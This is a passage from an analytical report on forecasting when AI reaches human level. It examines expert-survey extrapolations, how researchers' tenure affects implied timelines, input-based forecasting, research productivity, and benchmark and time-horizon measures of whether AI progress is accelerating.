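The eight people in the bottom row are also included in the 38 above them. Counting from 2020 instead of 2016 subtracts four years from every implied time, which reduces short times by a larger proportion than long ones. This raises the ratio of the longest median to the shortest from 5.2 to 5.9. Very long implied times were also more common among established researchers, with three of the 38 giving answers that implied more than 1,000 years, compared with one of the 69.

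### Why the reported percentages are not comparable

Dividing each researcher's fractional progress by their tenure doesn't give rates that can be compared directly. Each researcher measures from where the area stood when they joined, so one per cent is a different amount of progress for each.

Suppose an area has advanced four units a year for 20 years, from 0 to 80, and human level is 100. An established researcher who was there from the start has seen it cover 80% of the distance to human level, or 4% a year. A newer researcher who joined five years ago, when the area stood at 60, has seen it cover 20 of the remaining 40 units, which is 50%, or 10% a year. The newer researcher's rate is two and a half times the established one's, even though they agree on every fact and the area has advanced at a steady pace.

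Both people have the same 20 units to go, so their progress can be compared as a share of the remaining distance. The area covers four units a year, which is 20% of that distance, and the expression f/((1 − f)τ) gives 20% a year for both people. This expression is one divided by the implied time, so 28 years becomes 3.6% a year in the table's last column. On the same measure, the most common answer in Hanson's own survey, 5% in twenty years, is about 0.26% a year.

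### How large a gap acceleration can produce

Let D(τ) be an area's progress over the last τ years and L the distance it has left. A researcher with tenure τ who judges correctly will report f = D(τ)/(D(τ) + L). Putting this into the constant-rate formula gives the implied time:

T(τ) = τL/D(τ)

If the area has moved at a constant rate v, then D(τ) = vτ and the implied time is L/v, whatever the tenure. Answers from people with five years' experience and people with twenty should then imply the same date. Comparing them tests the constant-rate assumption without asking anyone about acceleration. If implied times rise with tenure, the average rate over a long period is lower than the recent rate, as expected in an accelerating area. If they fall with tenure, the area has been slowing down.

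The formula also limits the size of the gap. For a shorter tenure τ₁ and a longer one τ₂, the ratio of the implied times is:

T(τ₂)/T(τ₁) = (τ₂/τ₁) × D(τ₁)/D(τ₂)

Because the last twenty years include the last five, the area must have progressed at least as far in twenty years as in five, unless it has lost ground. The final factor therefore can't be greater than one. This means the ratio of the implied times can't exceed the ratio of the tenures, and the two are equal only if the area made no progress in the first fifteen years.

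The next table gives the ratio for tenures of 5 and 20 years under several histories.

| History of the area | Implied time at 20 years' tenure, divided by implied time at 5 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.0 |
| Rate doubles every 20 years | 1.3 |
| Rate doubles every 10 years | 1.6 |
| Rate doubles every 5 years | 2.1 |
| Rate doubles every 2 years | 3.3 |
| No progress until the last 5 years | 4.0 |

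Comparing the observed ratio of 5.2 with the limit requires the tenures of the people in each group, which AI Impacts does not give. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median career length of six years for the 2016 survey. If the 107 people whose answers gave the implied times were typical of that survey, their median was also six years, and the median for the 69 newer ones was six or less. The calculations below assume five years for the newer group and twenty for the most experienced.

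On that assumption, the two groups' answers contradict each other. The newer researchers' median implies that progress over the last five years equalled 18% of the distance left (5/28), while the veterans' median implies that progress over the last twenty years equalled only 14% of it (20/146). Because the twenty years include the five, both can be true only if the field lost ground in the earlier fifteen years, however sharply progress accelerated afterward.

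Other assumptions about tenure make the figures barely compatible. If the newer group had typically worked in the field for four years and the veterans for 25, the limit is 6.25, and the answers fit if 83% of the progress since 1991 came after 2012. If the tenures were three and 30 years, 52% of the progress since 1986 must have come in the last three. This is conceivable in computer vision, where deep learning transformed image recognition from 2012 onwards. It is harder to believe of learning theory, optimisation or planning algorithms, which participants also named as their areas.

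The larger group of 38 shows the same problem, so the problem doesn't depend on just eight people. Their median implied time is 3.2 times the newer group's. If the newer researchers had typically worked in their area for five years, acceleration could explain this only if the typical member of the larger group had worked in theirs for at least 16. That is possible, but 30 of the 38 had less than twenty years in their area, and some of those had presumably only just passed ten.

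The limit of four strictly applies only to two people judging the same area on the same scale. It also applies to group medians if both groups cover the same mix of areas and everyone in a group has the same tenure. Neither condition will have held exactly in 2016, so a ratio of 5.2 does not rule out acceleration as the full explanation. But it makes that explanation unlikely, especially since the rate would have to double every two years to produce a ratio of even 3.3.

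### Do newcomers overrate recent work?

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the pattern. One is that most of the progress happened recently, which it supports by noting that a majority in every tenure group reported acceleration. The other is that less experienced researchers may feel that progress is more significant than it is. Newcomers may overestimate D, the ground covered, or underestimate L, the ground left, like Hanson's newcomer who watches AlphaGo win and thinks the goal is almost in reach. Either error would shorten their implied times, and neither is subject to the limit.

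There is little sign that newer researchers name earlier dates for HLMI, as one would expect if they were simply more optimistic about AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* regressed each participant's median forecast in the 2016 survey on their seniority, citations, gender, region and question wording. One standard deviation of extra seniority went with a forecast about 10% longer, with a margin of error from 15% shorter to 42% longer. Even at the top of that range, two standard deviations would only double the forecast. The regression could detect large differences, since it found that people who had studied in North America as undergraduates gave forecasts almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

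Seniority in that regression means years since starting a PhD, which can be very different from tenure in a field. A professor who moved into deep learning in 2013 is senior but has a short tenure there. The 2023 survey offers a closer comparison, because Grace and colleagues divided 208 participants into four groups by time in the field. They found no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. On another question they found a modest difference, with 58% of all participants giving at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, compared with 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. But that question is about consequences, so the answers are little evidence of how fast people think their areas are moving.

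The direct forecasts fit the acceleration explanation well. If newcomers and veterans agree about where their areas stand and how fast those areas are progressing now, they should give similar dates for HLMI. Only the constant-rate formula would produce different dates for the two groups, because it averages the veterans' slow early years into their forecast.

Hanson's construal-level explanation, that people recall messy detail only when asked about their own area, fits the same evidence. Veterans have more detail to recall, so tenure should affect the fractions but not the direct forecasts, which is the pattern the surveys show. The direct forecasts are therefore evidence against general optimism among newcomers, but they don't rule out that newcomers overrate their own areas.

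Established researchers may also be the ones who are wrong. If people misremember where their area started, someone thinking back twenty years is likely to be further off than a newcomer thinking back five.

### Did participants take the length of the period into account?

The progress each group typically reported can be calculated from the assumed tenures and the median implied times. A researcher with five years' tenure and an implied time of 28 years has reported 15% progress, while one with twenty years' tenure and an implied time of 146 years has reported 12%. The established researchers therefore reported nearly the same amount of progress over a period four times as long.

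People might well respond this way if they find the question too hard. Someone who feels that their area has made a fair start, with most of the work ahead, may write 10% or 15% without thinking much about whether the period is five years or twenty. If everyone reported the same fraction, implied times would be proportional to tenure, and the ratio would be exactly four, the value the limit allows. The calculation can't distinguish this from an area where nothing happened until five years ago, because both produce equal fractions.

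Nobody has tested this explanation, and it relies on assumptions about how long researchers in each group have worked in the field. It still deserves some weight because it accounts for most of the gap without requiring an extreme history or a bias in either group.

If implied times rise with tenure, the overall median depends on the share of newcomers in the sample, which would also affect comparisons between surveys. A growing field will tend to look closer to its goal because it has many newcomers. In 2016, newcomers gave 69 of the 107 answers, which pulled the overall median down to 40 years, much closer to their 28 than to the 90 of more experienced researchers. Median tenure was five years in 2023, compared with a median career length of six in 2016. If the two figures measure the same thing and implied time is proportional to tenure, that difference alone would cut the median from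 40 years to about 33, roughly a third of the fall to 19 years in 2023, even if nobody changed their view of the field.

### Were the groups judging different areas?

The survey's questions are about the area each participant has worked in longest, so newer and established researchers are likely to report on different areas. Someone who spent fifteen years on Bayesian methods and then four on deep learning should answer about Bayesian methods, and will appear in the results as a veteran of an area they have left. Few people in 2016 could have reported twenty years of work in deep learning. Newcomers mostly enter areas that are attracting attention, often because of recent progress.

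Career moves may add to this effect. Researchers have reason to leave an area when its problems are nearly solved, while those in a slow area still have work to do after twenty years. Established researchers would then come disproportionately from slow areas, even if everyone judged their own area perfectly. Not everyone leaves, however. Faltings and Kautz still answered Hanson about constraint satisfaction, though both thought it had passed human level.

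AI Impacts published only one breakdown by area, between machine learning as a whole and narrower subfields, and it shows a modest difference. Counted from 2016, the medians are 36 and 48 years, a ratio of 1.3. But that breakdown is crude, and a comparison with Hanson's survey suggests that area could have a larger effect. His respondents and the eight veterans in the ESPAI all had at least twenty years in their fields, yet Hanson's median was about 380 years from the time of asking, 2.6 times the veterans' median. Tenure can't explain that difference, so it must come from some combination of area, question format and chance. These factors could also have widened the gap between newcomers and veterans in 2016.

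Chance is a concern with only eight answers. For a random sample of that size, the range from the second-shortest answer to the second-longest has a 93% chance of containing the true median. One of the eight answers is above 1,000 years, so they vary widely. AI Impacts also left out four participants who reported 100% or more. If two of them had twenty years' experience, restoring them would move the veterans' median one place toward the shorter answers, which could reduce it by decades in a group this small.

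The median for the 38 is much more precise, because the 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size covers only about the middle third of the answers. The threefold gap between people with under ten years of experience and everyone else is therefore more reliable than the fivefold one, which is only a rough indication that the gap continues to widen.

### What data would separate these explanations?

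If acceleration explains the gap, the newer group's 28 years is closer to what the current pace implies, and the veterans' 146 years mostly reflects slower progress in the past. If the gap arises because newcomers overrate recent work, the veterans' figure is better.

In their appendix on extrapolation from the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report one median for all respondents, with no separate results for newer and established researchers. They calculated it from each person's tenure and fraction, so the existing responses could be used to compare the two groups. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, has already reanalysed the forecasts of dates. According to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, anyone can use his code to analyse the data. The 2024 round, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580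 researchers*, would allow a further check if it repeated the fraction question.

Hanson's other suggestion, a correlation between tenure and rate, would use every answer and avoid arbitrary cut-offs at ten and twenty years. But calculating the rate involves dividing by tenure, so the two would correlate negatively even if people picked their fractions at random. Plotting the logarithm of implied time against the logarithm of tenure and measuring the slope would be better. A constant rate gives a slope of zero, a slowdown gives a negative slope, and acceleration gives a slope between zero and one. A history without setbacks cannot give a slope above one. With the tenures assumed here, the 2016 medians give a slope of about 1.2.

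Doing this separately within each area would show how much the mix of areas contributes, but the 2016 data have too few answers for that (107 across 42 areas). Even a large sample would leave one ambiguity, because people who ignore the length of the period also produce a slope of one.

Following the same people over time would help test whether optimism affects newer researchers' answers. Those who were new in 2016 had at least seven more years of experience by 2023, and if enthusiasm fades with experience, their view of the same stretch of progress should have become more sober. A 2019 survey came close to this design. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 held similar beliefs about advanced AI to the 2016 participants. But people who are new to a survey may not be new to their field, and the comparison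 covered direct beliefs about advanced AI, without estimates of the fraction of progress made, split by tenure.

The cleanest test would be to change the question slightly and ask everyone with at least five years in an area how far it has come in the last five. If acceleration explains the gap, newcomers and veterans in the same area should agree, because they are judging the same years from the same starting point. If newcomers overrate recent work, they will still report more progress than veterans. The survey could also ask veterans about the last twenty years. Anyone who gives the same fraction for both periods either believes that nothing happened in the first fifteen years or is ignoring the length of the period, and a follow-up question could settle which.

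## Does it matter whether progress is counted per year or per unit of effort?

Counting by effort can change the forecast from centuries to a few years, or leave it unchanged, depending on how progress responds to effort. The *inputs* to research are researchers' effort, computing power, data and money. In AI these have grown for decades, so a recent year of research uses far more of them than a year in the 1990s did. A researcher who reports 5% progress in twenty years is describing progress made while inputs were growing. Extending that pace for centuries requires an assumption about how inputs will change.

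The AI safety researcher Mark Xu made this objection to Hanson's forecasts, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI.

### From a savings account to a training run

Suppose you start with $1 and it grows by 10% a year. It takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. After 217 years you have $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, and multiplying by ten gives a total of about 2,170 years. That estimate is nine times too long, because the last $9 billion take only 24 years.

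The same method works on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step. The goal is ten steps away, so you are a tenth of the way there when you have $10. That takes about 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer, about 240 years.

Xu and Shulman then argue that Hanson's forecast assumes continued growth in computing power. The median in his survey, 372 years from 2020, is based on past rates of progress, and computing power grew roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years he asked about. Business as usual for 372 years would include that growth as well.

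Their calculation extends two trends over 372 years. World output has grown by about 3.5% a year, which would multiply the money available for the largest training run by about 10^5. The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, which would multiply what each dollar buys by about 10^48. Together, these trends would multiply the computing power available for the largest run by about 10^53. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they took as the frontier, used about 10^23 operations in training, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10^76.

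Xu and Shulman acknowledge that this extrapolation exceeds physical limits. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and all the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power that many irreversible operations. The figure is also far larger than any estimate of the computation evolution needed to produce human brains. Yet the calculation is conservative because it leaves out the rising share of the world's money spent on AI.

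Evolution did produce intelligence, so Xu and Shulman reject the forecast. They conclude that the last few tenfold increases in inputs will seem to cover much more ground than the first few did. Their example is the chimpanzee, which has more than a tenth as much brain tissue as a human and appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan had passed. But few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 90% of the way to human level. This view also fits the ESPAI participants' reports of acceleration and their direct forecasts.

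The absurd result shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. Progress may be concentrated near the end, or 5% may have been too low. If 5% was too low, the remaining distance is shorter than Hanson's respondents thought, and progress could still be steady per tenfold increase.

The comparison with evolution might also greatly understate how hard it is to produce intelligence. Intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so our existence can't show that evolution usually succeeds. Xu and Shulman doubt that this effect hides much of the difficulty, because of the timing of evolution's major steps and because similar abilities evolved independently in separate lineages.

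### Does the objection hold?

The most direct reply is that computing power may not be the bottleneck. If nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited hardware, the 10^53 would just happen while researchers worked out the ideas, and would not be a requirement.

Researchers disagree about how far this is true. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI experts, 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress. That answer has no upper limit, so it includes people who expect a hundredfold rise. A doubling would cut 372 years to 186, so most of the work would still depend on something other than hardware.

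Hanson might also accept the requirement. He has suggested that better algorithms arrive largely because better hardware lets researchers explore more ideas. When writing about a future economy run by *ems*, software copies of human brains, he already counts AI progress in economic doublings instead of years. At today's pace, the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived after ten of those doublings and the economy then doubled every month, he estimates that the remaining ten would take ten months. Twenty doublings make the economy a million times larger, which is much easier to accept than 10^53. The physically impossible part of the calculation comes from extending the fall in hardware prices. Xu sent Hanson a draft and received no response.

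The objection also weakens quickly as the implied time gets shorter. The median for 2016 ESPAI participants with at least twenty years in their area was 142 years, from which Xu and Shulman get a training run of 10^43 operations. They call this more arguable but still extremely high, since it suggests as much computation as evolution used, with no benefit from deliberate design. The median for all the 2016 answers was 36 years from 2020. By this report's arithmetic, the same growth rates then give about 10^28 operations, which is not absurd.

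Xu and Shulman object to these shorter forecasts for a different reason. Part of the progress in the years before the 2016 survey came from spending that grew much faster than the economy. The computing power used for the largest models grew about tenfold a year for several years, a rate nobody can sustain for thirty. Growth in inputs may therefore slow, which would make the forecasts too early, although Xu and Shulman still expect perceived progress to speed up near the end.

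### What researchers say the inputs contributed

In 2016 AI Impacts asked participants how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if there had been less of one input. Each version of the question got between 59 and 71 answers. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the medians differed by at most ten points.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
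|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The answers about hardware are the most useful here because they bear on the choice of scale. If each halving of cost brings equal progress, as on a logarithmic scale, AI would have made 46% less progress had the cost fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. If progress is proportional to the computing power a dollar buys, it would have made 75% less, a figure used as an example in the question. The median answers, 50% and 60%, are closer to the logarithmic figure.

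The question about researchers tests something else, since it supposes a workforce half as large throughout the decade but growing at the same rate. If progress were proportional to researcher-years, half the workforce would make half the progress. The median answer in 2016 was close to a square-root rule, under which halving the workforce slows progress by 29% and doubling it speeds progress up by 41%.

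The percentages add up to more than 200% in both years, so they don't divide up the credit for progress. Funding pays for researchers and hardware, and more hardware helps people find algorithms. In the 2023 round, participants again attached the most importance to cheaper computing and the least to researcher effort and algorithms. Grace and colleagues still thought the answers were spread evenly enough to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver, but they also suspected that some participants had misunderstood these questions.

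### Extrapolating by inputs

To extrapolate by doublings of an input, a forecaster divides the fractional progress made during the researcher's tenure by the number of times the input doubled in that period. The forecaster then works out how many more doublings the remaining distance needs and estimates how long they will take.

If computing power doubled every two years, the researcher who reports 10% progress in 20 years saw ten doublings, each worth 1% of the total distance. The remaining 90% will then take 90 doublings, or 180 years, which is the same as the constant-rate forecast. The two forecasts always agree when the input keeps doubling at its old pace, because each doubling takes the same number of years.

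Counting progress per unit of effort gives a much shorter estimate. If progress is proportional to the total computing power used, the remaining 90% needs nine times as much as the field has used in the twenty years so far. With use doubling every two years, that takes less than seven years. The table, calculated for this report, gives the years left under each assumption.

| Progress is proportional to | Computing power keeps doubling every 2 years | It doubles every 4 years from now on | It stops growing now |
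|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Doublings of computing power | 180 | 360 | never |
| Total computing power used | 7 | 10 | 26 |

A slowdown in inputs affects the middle row most. Someone who counts by doublings must therefore forecast input growth for the whole remaining period, while someone who counts by units hardly needs to, because the wait is short.

The researcher's account of the past helps to choose between the rows. If progress were proportional to computing power used, the second decade would have brought 32 times as much progress as the first, and any researcher would have noticed the difference. If it were proportional to doublings of computing power, both decades would have brought the same amount. Most ESPAI participants reported acceleration, so a pure doublings rule does not fit their answers unless their inputs were growing at a rising rate. It does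 fit the answers of Hanson's respondents who saw no change.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, extrapolate by inputs using a measured capability in place of a researcher's estimate. Their measure is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Computing power grew exponentially over the same years. Their forecasting rule is:

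future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

The derivation assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves as researchers spend compute on experiments, though ideas may get harder to find as efficiency rises. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that growth rate. Both sources of improvement therefore depend on compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

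On the simple trend, AI systems reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2029. If growth in OpenAI's spending slows from about 2028, as the company projects, the rule moves that date to 2033. For 80% success on tasks of that length, the delay is seven years. Later goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after spending growth slows.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and the computing power varies. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line but levelled off somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The historical ratio is also weak evidence of cause, because two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will have a stable ratio even if neither causes the other, and the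 number of AI researchers was growing as well. They show that their rule still holds if researchers' labour also matters, provided its growth slows along with that of compute. The rule fails if AI systems start to do the research themselves and improve algorithms rapidly without more hardware, a possibility they exclude by assumption.

### When each unit of effort achieves less

Growing inputs do not guarantee acceleration, because the same effort may achieve less as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In industry after industry, they found that the number of researchers was rising while their productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace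 now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

For chips, extrapolating progress per year worked, while extrapolating it per researcher would have failed badly. A forecaster in the early 1970s who correctly foresaw the larger workforce and assumed each researcher would keep contributing the same amount of growth would have predicted a doubling about every six weeks by now.

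Research productivity has also fallen outside the chip industry. As a general rule of thumb, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a summary from Stanford University, reports that research productivity at publicly traded companies fell by about 10% a year on average. These companies needed 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier for the same rate of growth.

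Nobody knows the corresponding figure for progress towards human-level AI, but the 13-year rule can illustrate how growing effort and falling productivity combine. Suppose that effort doubles every ten years, or grows by about 6.9% a year, while productivity falls by 5.3% a year. The rate of progress then rises by only 1.6% a year. For the researcher who reports 10% in 20 years, the growth-rate formula from earlier gives 78 more years, compared with 30 if productivity did not fall. If effort took longer than 13 years to double, progress would slow down even though more people were working on it every year.

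Whether chip research became harder or easier also depends on whether you count doublings or transistors. Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages, as economists usually do, and on that scale productivity fell. But four decades of doubling every two years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so the number each researcher added rose enormously.

### One dataset, two speeds

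A large test of AI systems on office work shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of answers by 41 language models to realistic work tasks. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Automation might arrive suddenly, as models start to succeed at tasks of a certain length (crashing waves), or gradually, as they improve at tasks of every length (rising tides). The results supported the gradual picture.

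Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years, while the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, but the first makes progress look steady and the second makes it look explosive.

They differ so much because success barely depends on a task's length. When a task takes a human ten times as long, the models' success rate falls only from 60% to about 53%. A gain of about eight percentage points in a year is therefore enough for models to reach a 60% success rate on tasks 22 times as long. The curve for METR's software tasks is four times as steep. At that slope, the same yearly improvement (measured in log-odds, the scale Mertens and colleagues use for their curve) would double the feasible length only about every 11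 months. If the curve were flat, any improvement would make the feasible length infinite. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by success rates.

The two measures even disagree about which standard of work is improving fastest.

| Standard the answer has to meet | Failure rate halves every | Feasible task length doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months |
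| Average worker | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months |
| Better than average worker | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months |

By failure rates, progress is slowest at the highest standard, while by task length it is fastest there.

The contrast between success rates and task length grows when both are extrapolated. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, at the minimally sufficient standard. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. By this report's arithmetic, if task length keeps doubling at the same rate until mid-2030, the success rate would be 60% on tasks that would take one person about 80,000 working years. The longest tasks in the data take a little over a week, so the 80,000-year figure is no better supported than Xu and Shulman's training run of 10^76 operations.

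The disagreement disappears once the forecaster names a specific goal, such as 90% success on tasks that take 1.5 hours. The leading models succeeded at about 60% of these tasks in mid-2024. The fitted curve gives the same date for reaching the goal, around mid-2029, whether the forecaster tracks the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks or the task length at which models reach 90% success.

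## How can one tell whether a field is accelerating?

The main ways to tell are to ask people who work in the field, to check whether the date implied by constant-rate extrapolation keeps changing from one survey to the next, and to measure performance repeatedly on a common scale. In AI, all three point to acceleration. The measurements, which give the most detail, show that the best AI systems began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024 and that the new pace has been fairly steady since.

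### What researchers report

Grace and colleagues report how participants in three rounds of ESPAI answered when asked whether progress was faster in the first or second half of their time in the area. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
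| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

The size of the majority is better evidence of acceleration than the fact that there was one. If progress had been steady and people had misremembered it at random, about as many would have chosen the first half as the second. Instead, people chose the second half over the first by nearly seven to one in 2016 and by more than three to one in the later rounds.

Memory errors may favour the second half, though, because recent advances are easier to recall and someone who spent their first years in an area as a student may have missed much of what was happening. One could measure this bias by asking the same question of people in a field whose pace is well documented.

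The percentages also don't measure how much progress sped up, so the fall from 67% to 60% doesn't mean that acceleration weakened. The fall could be due to chance, because the 2016 figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way if the 111 people who estimated their area's progress that year also answered this question.

The survey rounds cover different periods, which helps distinguish a single increase in pace from repeated ones. In 2016 the median participant had spent six years in the field, and so was comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. In 2023 the median was five years, so the comparison was between roughly 2018–2021 and 2021–2023. If deep learning had raised the pace only once, around 2012, the typical participant in 2023 would have seen only the faster pace and answered "about the same". Most participants in 2023 still said that the second half was faster.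 Either the pace rose again, or people tend to give this answer whatever happened.

### Does the implied date stay put?

If an area progresses at a constant rate, constant-rate extrapolation gives the same date whenever someone does the calculation. Suppose an area covered 20% of the distance to human level in the five years to 2016. At that rate the whole distance takes 25 years, so the area reaches human level in 2036. If the pace holds, it has covered 48% by 2023, and the forecast is still 2036. If it has covered 60% by 2023, progress has sped up, and the forecast becomes earlier, 2031.

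This test, like the comparison between newer and established researchers, doesn't depend on anyone remembering when progress was faster. The median date moved from 2056 in the 2016 survey, by AI Impacts' calculation, to about 2042 in the 2023 survey.

The size of the shift indicates how much faster progress would have to be. In 2016 the typical area had 40 years to go. Seven years later, in 2023, it had 19 to go, which makes the total from 2016 26 years instead of 40. By this report's arithmetic, progress since 2016 must have been about 1.5 times as fast as before. If the 2023 figure is read the other possible way, only about 14 years remained and the factor is 1.9.

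But different people answered in the two rounds. With a median tenure of five years, about half of the 2023 participants had started in their area in 2018 or later, so they could not have judged it in 2016. As calculated earlier, shorter tenures alone might have lowered the 2016 median from 40 years to about 33, which would reduce the factor to 1.3.

A change in the mix of areas surveyed could move the median date even if no area changed its pace. In a hypothetical field, one area is on course for 2035 and another for 2070. If 40% of participants work in the faster area in the first survey and 60% in the second, the median date moves from 2070 to 2035. Newcomers mostly enter active areas, so this effect probably makes later surveys look more optimistic.

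The direct forecasts for HLMI also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio. These shifts are a different kind of evidence, because a forecaster who correctly expects acceleration has no reason to change the date when the field accelerates. A shift means something surprised the forecasters or different forecasters answered.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years, but the dates for 32 specific tasks came forward by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which may have changed how researchers felt about AI as a whole more than their view of particular problems. AI Impacts hasn't published a median implied time for 2022, which would show whether the extrapolated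 date also jumped between the two surveys.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Measured performance doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. A *benchmark* is a standard set of problems on which researchers score AI models. It can't distinguish between models that fail almost every problem, or between models that solve almost all of them. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years.

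To get a longer series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

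Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has a score on a benchmark in common with each of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65.

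This calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, uses the same method with new data for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has a different numerical range.

To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two consecutive straight lines to the scores of models that were the most capable at their release, estimating the breakpoint from the data. The break came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This was just below the doubling they required to declare an acceleration.

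They also considered whether developers had got better at training for the tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine that leading AI companies report in their announcements with ten that the companies don't report. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is about two months' progress at the later rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

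People were often less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet the later step is larger on this scale, at about 1.0 unit compared with about 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, though they warn that their estimates for older models rest on little data. If they are right about the releases, researchers who follow an area closely could underreport acceleration, the opposite of the memory bias suggested above.

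### How much a break in the line proves

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rises steadily and then two, four or eight times as fast, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. They typically generated 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, about as dense as their real data.

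With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. The size of the acceleration had little effect on the delay, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

In simulations with no change of pace, the method also found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Because the fit can put the break anywhere, it will often find a place where random errors make the second line steeper than the first.

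A 38% false-alarm rate makes an alarm weak evidence by itself. If a doubling and no change are equally likely beforehand, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises the probability of acceleration from 50% to 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further and combining it with other evidence.

They also checked what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024 from a single straight line through the scores up to then. The line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately chosen a bad moment for the forecast, just as OpenAI was introducing *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

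The main analysis uses only scores from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from 2019 to 2022, the September 2024 forecast fell further short, because the slower early years flattened the trend line. The estimated acceleration also shrank to 1.7 times, with the break in mid-2024. Both datasets show progress speeding up in 2024, but the size of the speedup depends on which earlier years are used for comparison.

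Reasoning models can't fully explain a break in April 2024, since they arrived several months later. The fitted date may be imprecise. Describing the whole record with two straight lines can also place the bend somewhat before the event that caused it.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a second measured series, in a unit that is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each system's success rate against the time people need. A system's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

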